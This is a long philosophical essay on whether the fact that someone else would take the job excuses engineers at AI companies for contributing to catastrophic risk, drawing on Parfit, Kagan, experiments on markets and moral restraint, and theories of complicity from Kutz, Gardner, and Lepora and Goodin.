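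MacAskill tests these conditions on two people. Oskar Schindler made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. Anyone who objects to harmful jobs has to explain why these two men acted well.

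Examples like Schindler are persuasive, but only for people who resemble them. If Schindler had run his factories at full speed and kept the profits, he would have been just another supplier to the Nazi army. MacAskill's argument relies on the good a person does through her job or with her pay, so it doesn't cover an engineer who works exactly as her replacement would and keeps the salary. At most, she could conclude from it that nobody is worse off because she took the job.

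The argument also needs some limit on the jobs it can justify. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that replaceability alone doesn't provide one, because a drug dealer can also say that someone else would do his job. MacAskill does exclude hit men and concentration camp guards, because he thinks the moral reasons against those jobs are much stronger. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that replaceability may count in favour of jobs that do harm only indirectly, as part of a larger system, but not of jobs that grossly violate people's rights. The post's author replied with the example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison that wouldn't kill him by itself.

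Cholbi also holds, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, that some work is wrong in itself, such as developing deadlier microbes for use in war. AI work is harder to classify. An engineer who trains a model isn't attacking anyone, so by Chappell's test she could appeal to replaceability, unless imposing a serious risk on billions of people without their consent is itself a gross violation of their rights.

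### Counting one worker's effect

Comparing a worker with their likely replacement can greatly change the estimate of the harm they cause. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI company with 3,000 staff adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or about 26,700 per worker if divided equally.

Suppose one engineer speeds up the company's work 5% more than her replacement would, and the risk rises in proportion. By taking the job, she adds only 5% of an equal share, or about 1,330 expected deaths, because the rest of the risk would exist without her.

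Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains why a person's equal share of what a group achieves is the wrong measure of what their choice does. A flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people are ready to stand on a platform that will raise a lift and save them. I could join the four, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If I join, five of us save a hundred lives, so my equal share is twenty, which is more than ten. But the four would have saved the miners without me, so my joining them saves no one extra, and the ten people die.

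An equal share can also understate the difference one person makes. In Parfit's second case, only four people can reach the platform, and I am one of them. My share of the rescue is now 25 lives, and I could save 50 people elsewhere. If I went there, all 100 miners would die. Parfit concludes that I should compare everything that would happen if I acted one way with everything that would happen if I acted the other.

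By that standard, 1,330 is the right measure of the effect of the engineer's choice. A researcher whose idea was essential to the project would be more like the fourth rescuer, and might account for far more than 26,700.

Even 1,330 expected deaths is a lot for one career. If a charity could save a life for $5,000 (also an assumed figure), the engineer would have to donate about $6.7 million to save as many people. MacAskill would ask for more, because he accepts that causing a harm counts for more than providing a benefit of the same size. But the result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the company added a hundredth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, her effect would be about 13 expected deaths.

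Taking the job can also reduce expected deaths. If she holds the work back by 5% compared with her replacement, she prevents 1,330 expected deaths. If she finds a fault that a replacement would have missed, and fixing it cuts the company's added risk from 1 percentage point to 0.999, she prevents 80,000, three times an equal share of the harm. Someone who counted only shares would still record her as causing thousands of expected deaths.

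Replaceability therefore reduces the good that people can take credit for as well as the harm they can be blamed for. Cholbi describes a biochemist, Gina, who turns down a job lobbying for a drug that would help premature babies. Part of her defence is that several of her classmates could do the lobbying just as well. An engineer who works on safety can't take full credit for her improvements while dismissing the harm as something a replacement would have done anyway, unless she has reason to think the replacement would work as fast as she does but less carefully.

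### When replacement fails

In its early days, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit of which MacAskill was president, sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. Its 2015 article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* apologised for having presented a "misleadingly simple view".

80,000 Hours came to doubt that employers can replace skilled people as easily as this argument assumes. Sometimes an employer can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary, so the position stays empty. Even when the employer can find someone, the top candidate is often much better than the next. A person who seems to do a lot of harm still does a lot even if their true effect is half as large.

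The estimate rises sharply if the position might stay empty. If nobody replaced the engineer and nobody else did her work, turning down the job would prevent about 26,700 expected deaths. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance that the company hires the slightly slower replacement. Taking the job would then add about 3,900 expected deaths, nearly three times the original estimate.

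So the excuse is weakest for the people AI companies most want to hire. A company that offers a researcher seven figures evidently doesn't think the next applicant would do as well. The excuse is stronger for a competent programmer with hundreds of rivals for the same job, and perhaps strongest for a cook at the company.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because it leaves out the rest of the chain of replacements, which he calls the iteration effect. Suppose the engineer turns the job down and the company hires Omar from a rival AI company. The rival then replaces Omar with Petra, who was writing software for a bank, and the bank promotes a trainee.

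The first company has lost very little, because Omar is nearly as good as the engineer. But the industry now has Petra instead of the engineer, and Petra may be much worse at building AI. If the danger comes from the whole industry, the engineer's refusal has done more good than we would conclude from comparing the engineer only with Omar. The chain could also make refusing worse, for example if Omar had been doing safety research at a university that then couldn't replace him. The engineer's refusal would then have moved a careful researcher into a dangerous company.

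An applicant can't trace such a chain in advance. She can ask the company what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours recommends, but she will rarely know who would take the next job in the chain. Her estimate of 1,330 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That makes it hard for her to justify taking the job by confidently claiming that her choice makes no difference.

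### Contributions too small to notice

An engineer can also say that her work is too small a part of the whole to matter, whoever does it. Glover tells a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. Before their next raid, they feel guilty, but then they notice that each lunch is a hundred beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit leaves believing that he has harmed nobody.

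Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, someone who contributes a hundredth of it has done a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody could notice that part on its own. He doesn't extend this to outcomes with a sharp cut-off, such as elections, where a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect on the result.

In Parfit's grimmer version, each of a thousand torturers used to turn the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

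Parfit offers two explanations. Each torturer may add an imperceptible amount of pain to a thousand people, which comes to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. Or it may be wrong to press the button because the torturers together cause great suffering, even if no single press does. To separate these explanations, Parfit imagines that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once, and no victim feels a difference. Parfit is inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but knows that many people disagree, so he prefers the explanation based on what the torturers do together.

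Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks that each person's own act can explain what is wrong. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens farms raise. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised. This holds for any crate size, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion.

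Kagan argues that the torturers are in a similar position. The victim says he isn't in pain before anyone turns a switch, and says he is after a thousand turns. His answer must change at some turn, so at least one turn must make a difference he can notice. A torturer who doesn't know which turn that is risks being the one who makes it.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people sometimes know enough to rule out such a chance. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could in principle cause him to print another 5,000 shirts. If the chance of that were 1 in 5,000, the expected effect of buying a shirt would be one more shirt printed. Given his sales record, the chance is far smaller, so the expected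 effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that waste and spare capacity in real supply chains often protect producers from small changes in demand in the same way.

He is right that Kagan's argument can't establish the size of an effect without facts about the particular case. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable*, a 2020 blog post, plays down how much this matters by pointing out that the same facts often make a group's restraint useless too. If a thousand extra people bought Richard's shirts in a normal month, they wouldn't change his next print run either. Several thousand would, so a group can still make a difference even when its members know that none of them would do so alone.

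AI companies probably have some slack of this kind. A project manager may build spare weeks into a schedule, so that one engineer's extra speed doesn't bring the release forward. But slack matters less when the stakes are so high. Even if it reduced the expected effect of the engineer's choice by 99%, about 13 of the 1,330 expected deaths would remain. Parfit makes a similar point about a nuclear engineer, for whom it may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. A reactor also has many parts, and if its designers ignored every risk of that size, there would soon be a disaster.

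Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value can explain all these cases. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her objection that the cases involve either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. Even if Kagan is right that the victim must notice one of the turns, the victim might notice only a very slight increase in pain.

Nefsky doesn't think an appeal to the group is enough either. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert and ten thousand people each have a pint of water. Any water poured into a cart will be shared among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little to feel. Parfit thinks each person should pour in her pint because together they would relieve the men's thirst.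 Nefsky asks why a pint that changes nothing counts as part of what relieves it. Appeals to fairness have the same problem, because it isn't clear what is unfair about keeping back water that wouldn't help. She thinks a good answer must first explain how one pint could play a significant part in relieving the thirst.

This is a serious problem for Parfit's explanation of the torturers' guilt, but less of one for the AI example. Thirst and pain are feelings, so it is natural to doubt that they can change without anyone noticing, but a risk can rise without anyone feeling it. As Parfit says, one might plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance.

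### The queue for the job

If a replacement would have done the same work with the same effects, the engineer did no extra harm by taking the job. Someone who judges acts only by their effects should then agree that taking it wasn't wrong. She would have a justification and wouldn't need an excuse. With plausible figures, though, the effects are rarely identical, and even a small difference can mean many expected deaths.

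Premise 2 would be doubtful even if the worker and the replacement were identical. If a hundred equally able chemists were waiting for a job in a nerve gas factory, the first could accept it and truthfully say that the second would have taken it. The second could have said the same about the third. Each chemist has this excuse because the others are willing to do something terrible. If the excuse removed all blame, a weapons maker could make its staff innocent by attracting more applicants.

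Accepting this excuse would also make blame depend on facts that people don't know. Suppose two chemists take identical jobs at different factories, each believing that nobody else wants the work. One is wrong, because his employer has many other applicants. Only the other chemist made a difference by taking the job, but the two are surely equally to blame.

Parfit holds that if two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, each acts wrongly because together they kill him. Rival AI companies that are already building dangerous models are rather like the second gunman. Someone who would take a job if another person refused it is not, because she hasn't done anything yet. But 80,000 Hours points out that it would still be wrong to shoot someone even if you knew a hit man was about to do it. Theories of complicity try to explain how a person can share in a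 wrong without making a difference to it.

The weaker version of premise 2, that people are less to blame when the harm didn't depend on them, is more plausible. An engineer who could stop a catastrophe by resigning has an overwhelming reason to resign. An engineer with good grounds for thinking her resignation would change nothing lacks that reason, and staying may be less bad. But Jones, in Frankfurt's thought experiment, seemed responsible because he acted for his own reasons, and an engineer who would have stayed for the money even if nobody could replace her seems responsible for the same reason.

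## What experiments show about markets and moral restraint

It is usually impossible to know whether someone who did harm would have refused if nobody else could have replaced her. But economists can test how replaceability affects groups of people. They offer one group money to cause a harm that depends on each person's choice alone, and offer another group the same money when somebody else will probably cause the harm anyway. If more people in the second group accept, replaceability has made people more willing to do harm.

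### Ten euros or a mouse's life

Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known experiment on markets and morals, published in *Science* in 2013. They offered people in Bonn money to let a healthy mouse die. Participants saw pictures of a mouse and a video of one being killed, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Some participants then decided alone whether to take €10 and let their mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. A third group traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

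Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46%) took the money. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 26 of the 36 sellers who bargained in pairs (72%) accepted €10 or less. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 76% did so in the larger market.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. The University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) gives several possible reasons: traders can share the guilt, they see others breaking the same moral rule, and in a large market they can tell themselves that someone else will trade if they don't.

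But the people who decided alone chose only once, while the pairs played ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. In a study of 666 students in Zurich, Bartling and colleagues tested whether the repetition mattered. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, a leprosy patient in India lost a 60-franc donation for surgery. The table shows the share who would accept 10 francs or less.

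| Setting | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between one decision outside a market and ten rounds inside one is almost the same as the gap Falk and Szech found, but nearly all of it comes from repetition. This is partly because someone who plays ten rounds has ten chances to lapse, and the figures are based on the worst one. The share of people who lapse still rises, to about 57% with or without a market, when each person's median price is used instead. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a bad one in another. An employee who returns to the same work every week has many opportunities to do that.

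Breyer and Weimann (2014) had already called Falk and Szech's claim unfounded and argued that the data support the opposite conclusion. However, Ziegler and colleagues did find a market effect when they kept the number of rounds equal. Over four rounds, 59% of people deciding alone gave up a €1.50 donation at least once for that amount or less, compared with 89% of people who could each make one trade per round. In the first round, the gap was smaller (49% versus 62%) and only marginally significant, and they hadn't preregistered the comparison. It is still unclear whether trading itself makes people behave worse.

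### When no one person is decisive

Replaceability is easier to study without prices and bargaining. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each member chose privately whether to take €10, and if even one of them did, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse. (The 124 match those in the 2013 experiment in both number and result, so the two studies probably share them.)

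Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability a person assigns to being decisive, meaning that the other seven all refuse. Let *c* be the moral cost to her of eight dead mice, on a scale where €10 is worth 1. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice may die anyway. She therefore takes the money if *c* is no more than 1/*p*. Someone who would want €50 to kill eight mice has a *c* of 5, so she would refuse €10 if she were sure to be decisive, but accept it if she put *p* at 20% or less. Each person who reasons this way lowers *p* for the others, which gives more of them a reason to accept.

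Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive were more likely to take the money. About half put their chance of being decisive above 10%, but given how many people accepted, the actual chance was about 0.2%. Falk and colleagues estimate that if people had known this, almost nobody who weighed the consequences would have refused. But of those who were certain they wouldn't be decisive, 17.9% refused anyway.

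At least one person in each of the sixteen groups took the money, so every mouse died. The rule caused more of these deaths than any decline in people's behaviour did. If 54% of group members had refused, as people did when deciding alone, all eight members would still have refused in less than 1% of groups. Premise 1 of the systemic argument, that the harm would have come about whoever held the positions, is therefore very nearly true of these groups, even though two in five members refused.

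It is harder to say how many people took the money *because* they were replaceable. If 46 in 100 would take it alone and 59 would in a group, replaceability seems to account for only 13 of the 59. But people deciding alone were choosing whether to kill one mouse, while the groups were choosing whether to kill eight. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if they alone decided, in which case replaceability accounts for about 50 of the 59. That estimate relies on assumptions about how moral costs vary between people, and on what participants said about their chances of affecting the outcome. They were asked just after choosing, when they had a motive to understate those chances. The true number could be well between 13 and 50.

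A second experiment offered a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. People were again more selfish in groups. Playing a second time made group members more selfish but not people deciding alone, so repetition alone doesn't always weaken restraint. When group members chose in turn, hardly anyone refused the money after learning that someone else had already taken it. Falk and colleagues also asked uninvolved people to predict the results. These predictions were close to the participants' own, which suggests that participants weren't just making up convenient beliefs.

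### Why a norm sometimes fails

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) tested whether people still use the replacement excuse when a social norm condemns the act. They found that people didn't use it if a norm classed the selfish choice as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to be selfish when somebody else could make the selfish choice instead. In the version published in 2023, they conclude only that a clear norm may limit the excuse's effect.

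Ziegler and colleagues' main experiment seems to contradict this. Five buyers and five sellers, mostly students in Amsterdam, traded with each other, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation that would have vaccinated two people against measles. The earliest trades earned a buyer and seller several euros between them, but the gain eventually shrank to 20 cents.

A hundred people took part in each of three kinds of market. Each person could make one trade per round in the first and three in the second. A trader who held back in these two markets reduced the number of trades that could take place, and the groups made 75.5% and 78.3% of the possible trades, respectively. In the third, anyone could make all fifteen trades, so others could take any trade that one person turned down. These groups made 99% of the possible trades.

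In the third market, 83% of traders tried to get a share of the last 20 cents. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents each. Of those who had valued the donations more than the typical trader, 72% also tried to make the last trades, so a few greedy traders can't explain the result. Groups made up entirely of people with middling moral concerns still made 99.8% of the trades.

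Ziegler and colleagues also changed what people expected of each other. Before the thirteenth trade, they told some traders about an earlier session in which many people had tried to make that trade, and told others about a session in which nobody had. Of those who could make the first offers, 70% in the first group tried to trade, compared with 44% in the second. This is better evidence that expectations affect choices than a correlation between the two would be, because people who want to trade may persuade themselves that everyone else does too.

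The traders knew that others disapproved. On average they rated cancelling a donation as at least somewhat inappropriate, and the rating was about the same in all three markets. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a norm can restrain people in one setting and fail in another. Bartling and Özdemir studied simpler decisions outside a market. In Ziegler and colleagues' market, traders had 14 seconds to respond to each offer, could see that trading was continuing, and had good reason to think holding back would achieve nothing. The norm may also have been weaker in the market, since participants judged cancelling a donation less harshly there than outside it. A norm probably works best when it is strong and people expect others to follow it, but neither study varied both the norm and the type of market,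 so this explanation is untested.

If it is right, nearly all the staff of an AI company could disapprove of a rushed release and still work on it. They might also misjudge each other's views. After trading in markets where people could make several trades, participants underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations. Stigma might strengthen a norm against dangerous work, but it would do less good if everyone still expected their colleagues to carry on.

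Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each trader can trade, so that each person's restraint counts. A limit on total trade could have the opposite effect, because others would use up whatever a scrupulous trader left. By the same reasoning, restraint by staff at an AI company would achieve more if governments limited each company separately than if the whole industry shared one limit.

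### Flights, shirts and apples

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse on a broader group, in a preregistered survey experiment with 2,369 people from a representative German sample. Participants chose between cheaper products with high carbon emissions and more expensive ones with lower emissions: a flight or a train from Munich to Paris, an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, and apples from New Zealand or Germany. The choices were hypothetical, but one participant in five had a choice converted into real money. If they had chosen the cheaper product, they received the price difference, and if not, their choice triggered a donation to cut emissions.

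Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. This raised the share choosing to fly by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who read nothing extra. The equivalent statement about shirts raised the share choosing the ordinary one by 5.4 points, a marginally significant effect. The one about apples had no significant effect. Another excuse, that the seat might stay empty or the product might go to waste, had larger effects of 12.1 points for flights, 11.5 for shirts and 7.9 for apples.

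A later version of the study, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann 2026), weakens the evidence that the replacement excuse affects choices. The excuse's effect did not differ significantly from that of background information about the products. But that information mentioned that other people could buy the shirts and apples or were facing the same choice of transport, so it may have suggested the excuse too. Participants also overestimated the share of others who chose selfishly, by 11 to 23 percentage points. Correcting this mistake in a follow-up did not reduce the effect of the waste excuse on their choices, so telling people that others are less selfish than they think may not be enough to change behaviour.

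In another experiment, Holzmann compared a market with one buyer to a market in which a second buyer could buy whatever the first left. Total purchases, and so emissions, were higher with two buyers. This seems to have happened mainly because second buyers bought what was left, not because first buyers used them as an excuse to buy more. A system can therefore increase harm without making the people in it less scrupulous.

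### From students to specialists

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, most people who would have turned down 20 cents on their own tried to get a share of it in a market, so their characters explain little of the difference between the two settings. But about one trader in six didn't try to make the last trades, so not everyone would have done the same, even in a market where nearly every trade goes ahead.

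These results don't settle premise 2, that nobody is to blame for a harm that would have happened whoever held the positions. We can know that 83% of people will give in to a temptation without knowing whether to excuse them. Traders judged cancelling a donation about as inappropriate when others could replace them as when nobody could, which suggests that they didn't accept replaceability as a justification. They could be wrong. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron chief financial officer who went to prison for his part in hiding the energy company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

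It is also unclear how well the results apply to AI companies. The laboratory participants were mostly students, who played for small sums and caused a definite harm. An engineer at an AI company may earn a seven-figure salary for work that slightly increases a risk of killing everyone. The size of the harm might make her more careful than the students, but the salary and the uncertainty could make her less careful. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which uncertainty about a charity's impact gave people an excuse not to donate.

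Engineers also choose their employers, while the experimenters assigned people to conditions at random. In another experiment that Ziegler and colleagues cite, morally questionable tasks came to pay more, and people sorted themselves between tasks accordingly. If the people who mind the risk least take the jobs in AI, the average engineer may show less restraint than the average student. But some people join AI companies because they are worried about the risk, and a rare specialist is harder to replace than a trader in a laboratory. The harm could also kill the specialist herself, which gives her a reason for restraint that none of the participants had.

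## Complicity without making a difference

In the experiments with groups of eight, hardly anyone who took the €10 could have saved the mice by refusing it. Theories of complicity try to explain how people can share in a wrong they could not have prevented. Philosophers disagree about whether joining in is enough to make someone complicit, or whether the person must also help to cause the wrong.

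### The bombing of Dresden

Over three days in February 1945, Allied bombing raids created a firestorm in Dresden that killed tens of thousands of civilians (*Overdetermined Atrocities*, 2012). The philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raids as a central case in his book *Complicity* (2000). About 1,000 planes carrying 8,000 crewmen dropped the bombs, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about the book. If one plane had stayed behind, just as many people would have died, so no single crewman made a difference to the deaths or could have prevented them. If people are accountable only for what they change or control, none of the 8,000 is accountable for Dresden.

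Kutz rejects that conclusion. Under his complicity principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause, "independently of the actual difference I make". A crewman is linked to the firestorm by his participatory intention, meaning his intention to do his part in something a group is doing together. A navigator who plots the course to Dresden has that intention even if a dozen others could have plotted it.

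On Kutz's account, a person can be complicit in a harm without wanting it. *Omitting to Emit* (Eriksson 2019), a thesis on the ethics of greenhouse gas emissions, explains that on this account someone can be complicit in making chemical weapons while caring only about the profit. This matters for dangerous industries, where hardly anyone aims to cause harm.

The blog post suggests that individual crewmen owe regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany, though it doesn't accuse them of homicide. It also suggests that there would be something wrong with a crewman who didn't care about the deaths because his own plane hadn't added to them. *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of Kutz (2000), treats participation as only a "threshold condition". Anyone who meets it is accountable in some form, but the form depends on her relationship to the victims, the other participants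 and onlookers.

### Help that nobody needed

The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks there is no complicity without a causal contribution. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who affect the world through what principals do. If a burglar breaks in with a borrowed crowbar, the lender has contributed to the burglary, even if the burglar could have got in without it. If the crowbar made no contribution, the lender only tried to help.

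This doesn't help an engineer who says that her work makes no difference, because a causal contribution in Gardner's sense is not the same as counterfactual impact. He considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else will sell the weapons if he doesn't. Gardner accepts that the total number of sales may be the same either way, but he denies that the dealer's added sales and the competitor's lost sales cancel out, because the dealer must answer for his own sales in a way that he needn't answer for other people's. The dealer can use his competitors' sales to justify his own only if he deals in arms *in order to* prevent theirs, which few arms dealers do.

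That condition excludes people who do good by accident. Suppose an arms dealer supplies one army purely for profit, which keeps out a competitor who would have armed both sides. Fewer people die because of him, but on Gardner's view he has no justification. It seems right that he deserves no credit. But if he learns of the competitor, he has a good reason to continue, and he could start acting on it. Most people have mixed reasons for taking a job, so it helps to ask whether they would leave if the good reason disappeared.

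In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) replies to Gardner with the case of the American government lawyers who argued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that laws against torture didn't protect many of the government's prisoners. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to approve them, and some may have happened before they wrote their memoranda. He concludes that an accomplice's act need only be one that might have made a difference.

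The two philosophers agree about more cases than they seem to. A memorandum that reassures an interrogator helps him even if he would have gone ahead anyway, so Gardner could also call its author an accomplice. They disagree about help that has no effect, such as a spare set of tools that a burglar never uses. If an engineer at an AI company writes code that never reaches a model, they might disagree about whether she is complicit. If the company uses her code, both can hold her complicit in any wrong it does with the model, even if a colleague would have written the same code.

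### Grading complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), their summary of their own book, defines it as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that causes the wrong or potentially does so. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. An accomplice, by contrast, doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a formula for how much blame she deserves, which has four factors:

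- *Badness* is how bad the wrong itself is, whatever excuses the wrongdoer may have. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. The killing is just as bad although Jim acted under duress, and Sam is more to blame for it than Jim.
- *Responsibility* depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that what she was contributing to was wrong. If she didn't know but could and should have known, that counts as knowing.
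- *Contribution* covers how essential her help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much of the planning she did.
- *Shared purpose* is how far her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and how much they guide what she does.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online explanation of the book, gives the formula as

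blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility multiplies both terms in the formula for blame, so people who aren't responsible for an act aren't to blame for it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit in the robbery but not to blame. Someone who shares none of the robbers' aims can still be to blame through the first term, which measures their contribution to the robbery.

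A contribution can count as complicity without being necessary. Suppose two assassins wait for the same victim and the first one kills him. The second was still potentially essential, because the first might have missed. A replaceable engineer can be potentially essential too. The company would probably have found somebody else, but it might not have.

Oddly, the formula doesn't multiply the second term by badness, so sharing a wrongdoer's purpose adds as much blame for a petty fraud as for a massacre. Its factors also have no natural units. The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of blame.

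### Three workers at a heater company

Suppose a company sells gas heaters that leak carbon monoxide. Its managers know the leaks kill people but have decided that paying compensation costs less than fixing the fault. If the company closed, a competitor would sell the same heaters.

Three of its employees know all this. The designer drew up the heater to meet a target price. The accountant keeps the books, including the fund for compensating families. The inspector took her job because she had read about the deaths. She rejects the worst heaters, which prevents eight deaths a year, but twenty people still die. Her likely replacement would pass everything. But shops won't stock a heater without an inspector's stamp, so her stamp also helps sell the heaters that kill the twenty.

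The table applies Lepora and Goodin's formula to the three of them. The figures are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Worker | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Accountant | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Inspector | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The designer is complicit on every account. He intends to do his part in making the heaters, his drawings help to cause the deaths, and he wants the product to succeed. He can say that another designer would have drawn the same heater, but Gardner would answer that this designer didn't take the job to keep the other one out.

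The accountant does much less to cause the deaths, though the company could hardly trade without accounts. On Kutz's view, she is complicit if she sees her work as her part in running the business. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative, on which a professional can be complicit because her role depends on the norms of the organisation she works for. If the company's norms treat a customer's death as an ordinary expense, she does her job well by those norms when she records it as one.

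The accounts differ most over the inspector. Under Kutz's principle, whether she is complicit depends on how one describes what she is doing. She means to do her part in the company's inspections, but not in its plan to sell leaking heaters. Courts have had the same difficulty. When Kutz wrote in 2007, most American courts required an accomplice to intend to help the crime along, while in Britain and the Commonwealth an accomplice needed only to know that the act would tend to help. If the company's sales were a crime, the inspector would probably escape liability under the American rule but not under the British one.

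Gardner would ask for the inspector's justification before calling her an accomplice. She works there to prevent deaths, and she does prevent them. If that is a good enough reason, she isn't complicit at all. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy, so on his view the inspector is an accomplice only if she deserves blame.

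Lepora and Goodin think that someone can be complicit and still be doing the right thing. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, describes the case that prompted it. A young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. She wanted to limit the harm, but wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. She and Goodin conclude that contributing to a wrong may be the best thing to do in a bad situation, although it remains an evil. They also want people to recognise that they have "a case to answer" before they get used to what they are doing.

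This seems the best description of the inspector. Her stamp reassures customers who then die, and she would be missing something if that didn't trouble her. But the formula alone is misleading, because it assigns her more blame than the accountant by counting the help her stamp gives and leaving out the eight people she saves. Lepora and Goodin weigh that kind of good separately, after working out the blame for the contribution.

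The inspector's defence also depends on what the company does with her reports. If managers start selling the heaters she rejects, she no longer saves anyone, but her stamp still helps sell heaters. She would then contribute as much as before, but without the reason that justified it. Someone who joins an AI company to make its models safer has to watch for the same change.

### The cleaner

Kutz's principle may include too many people. A cleaner at the heater factory intends to do his part in keeping it running, so he seems to participate in what it does. Kutz can reply that participation is only a threshold, and that a cleaner who crosses it might owe very little. That is reasonable, but it means we can infer very little about how someone has behaved from the fact that they are complicit.

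Eriksson objects that the principle also leaves people out. He discusses an assembly worker at a car company who simply enjoys the task and a shipping clerk who only wants to earn a living. Neither intends to further the company's goals, so neither seems to have a participatory intention, even if both know about the harm and could work elsewhere. Kutz answers that people who work with a group for a long time tend to start seeing themselves as part of it. Eriksson doubts that this happens to people who dislike what the group is doing.

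Eriksson has the stronger argument here. If complicity depended on how employees think of their work, the heater company's accountant could escape it by taking no interest in what the company sells. A more conscientious accountant, who thought about how her work fitted into the company's business, would be complicit for doing the same job.

The cleaner is easier to assess with Lepora and Goodin's factors. If he doesn't know about the leaks and has no reason to, he bears no responsibility. If he does know, his contribution is still tiny, and he probably doesn't care how many heaters the company sells.

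### When the wrong is in dispute

A person can be an accomplice only if someone else does wrong. The heater company is plainly doing wrong, but an AI company may be imposing a risk that its leaders believe they can justify. If they are right, the company is not doing wrong by imposing that risk, so its engineers are not complicit.

Imposing a risk can itself be wrong, so it doesn't matter much that no catastrophe has happened. Kutz points out that the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, makes people liable for trying to help with a crime that never takes place.

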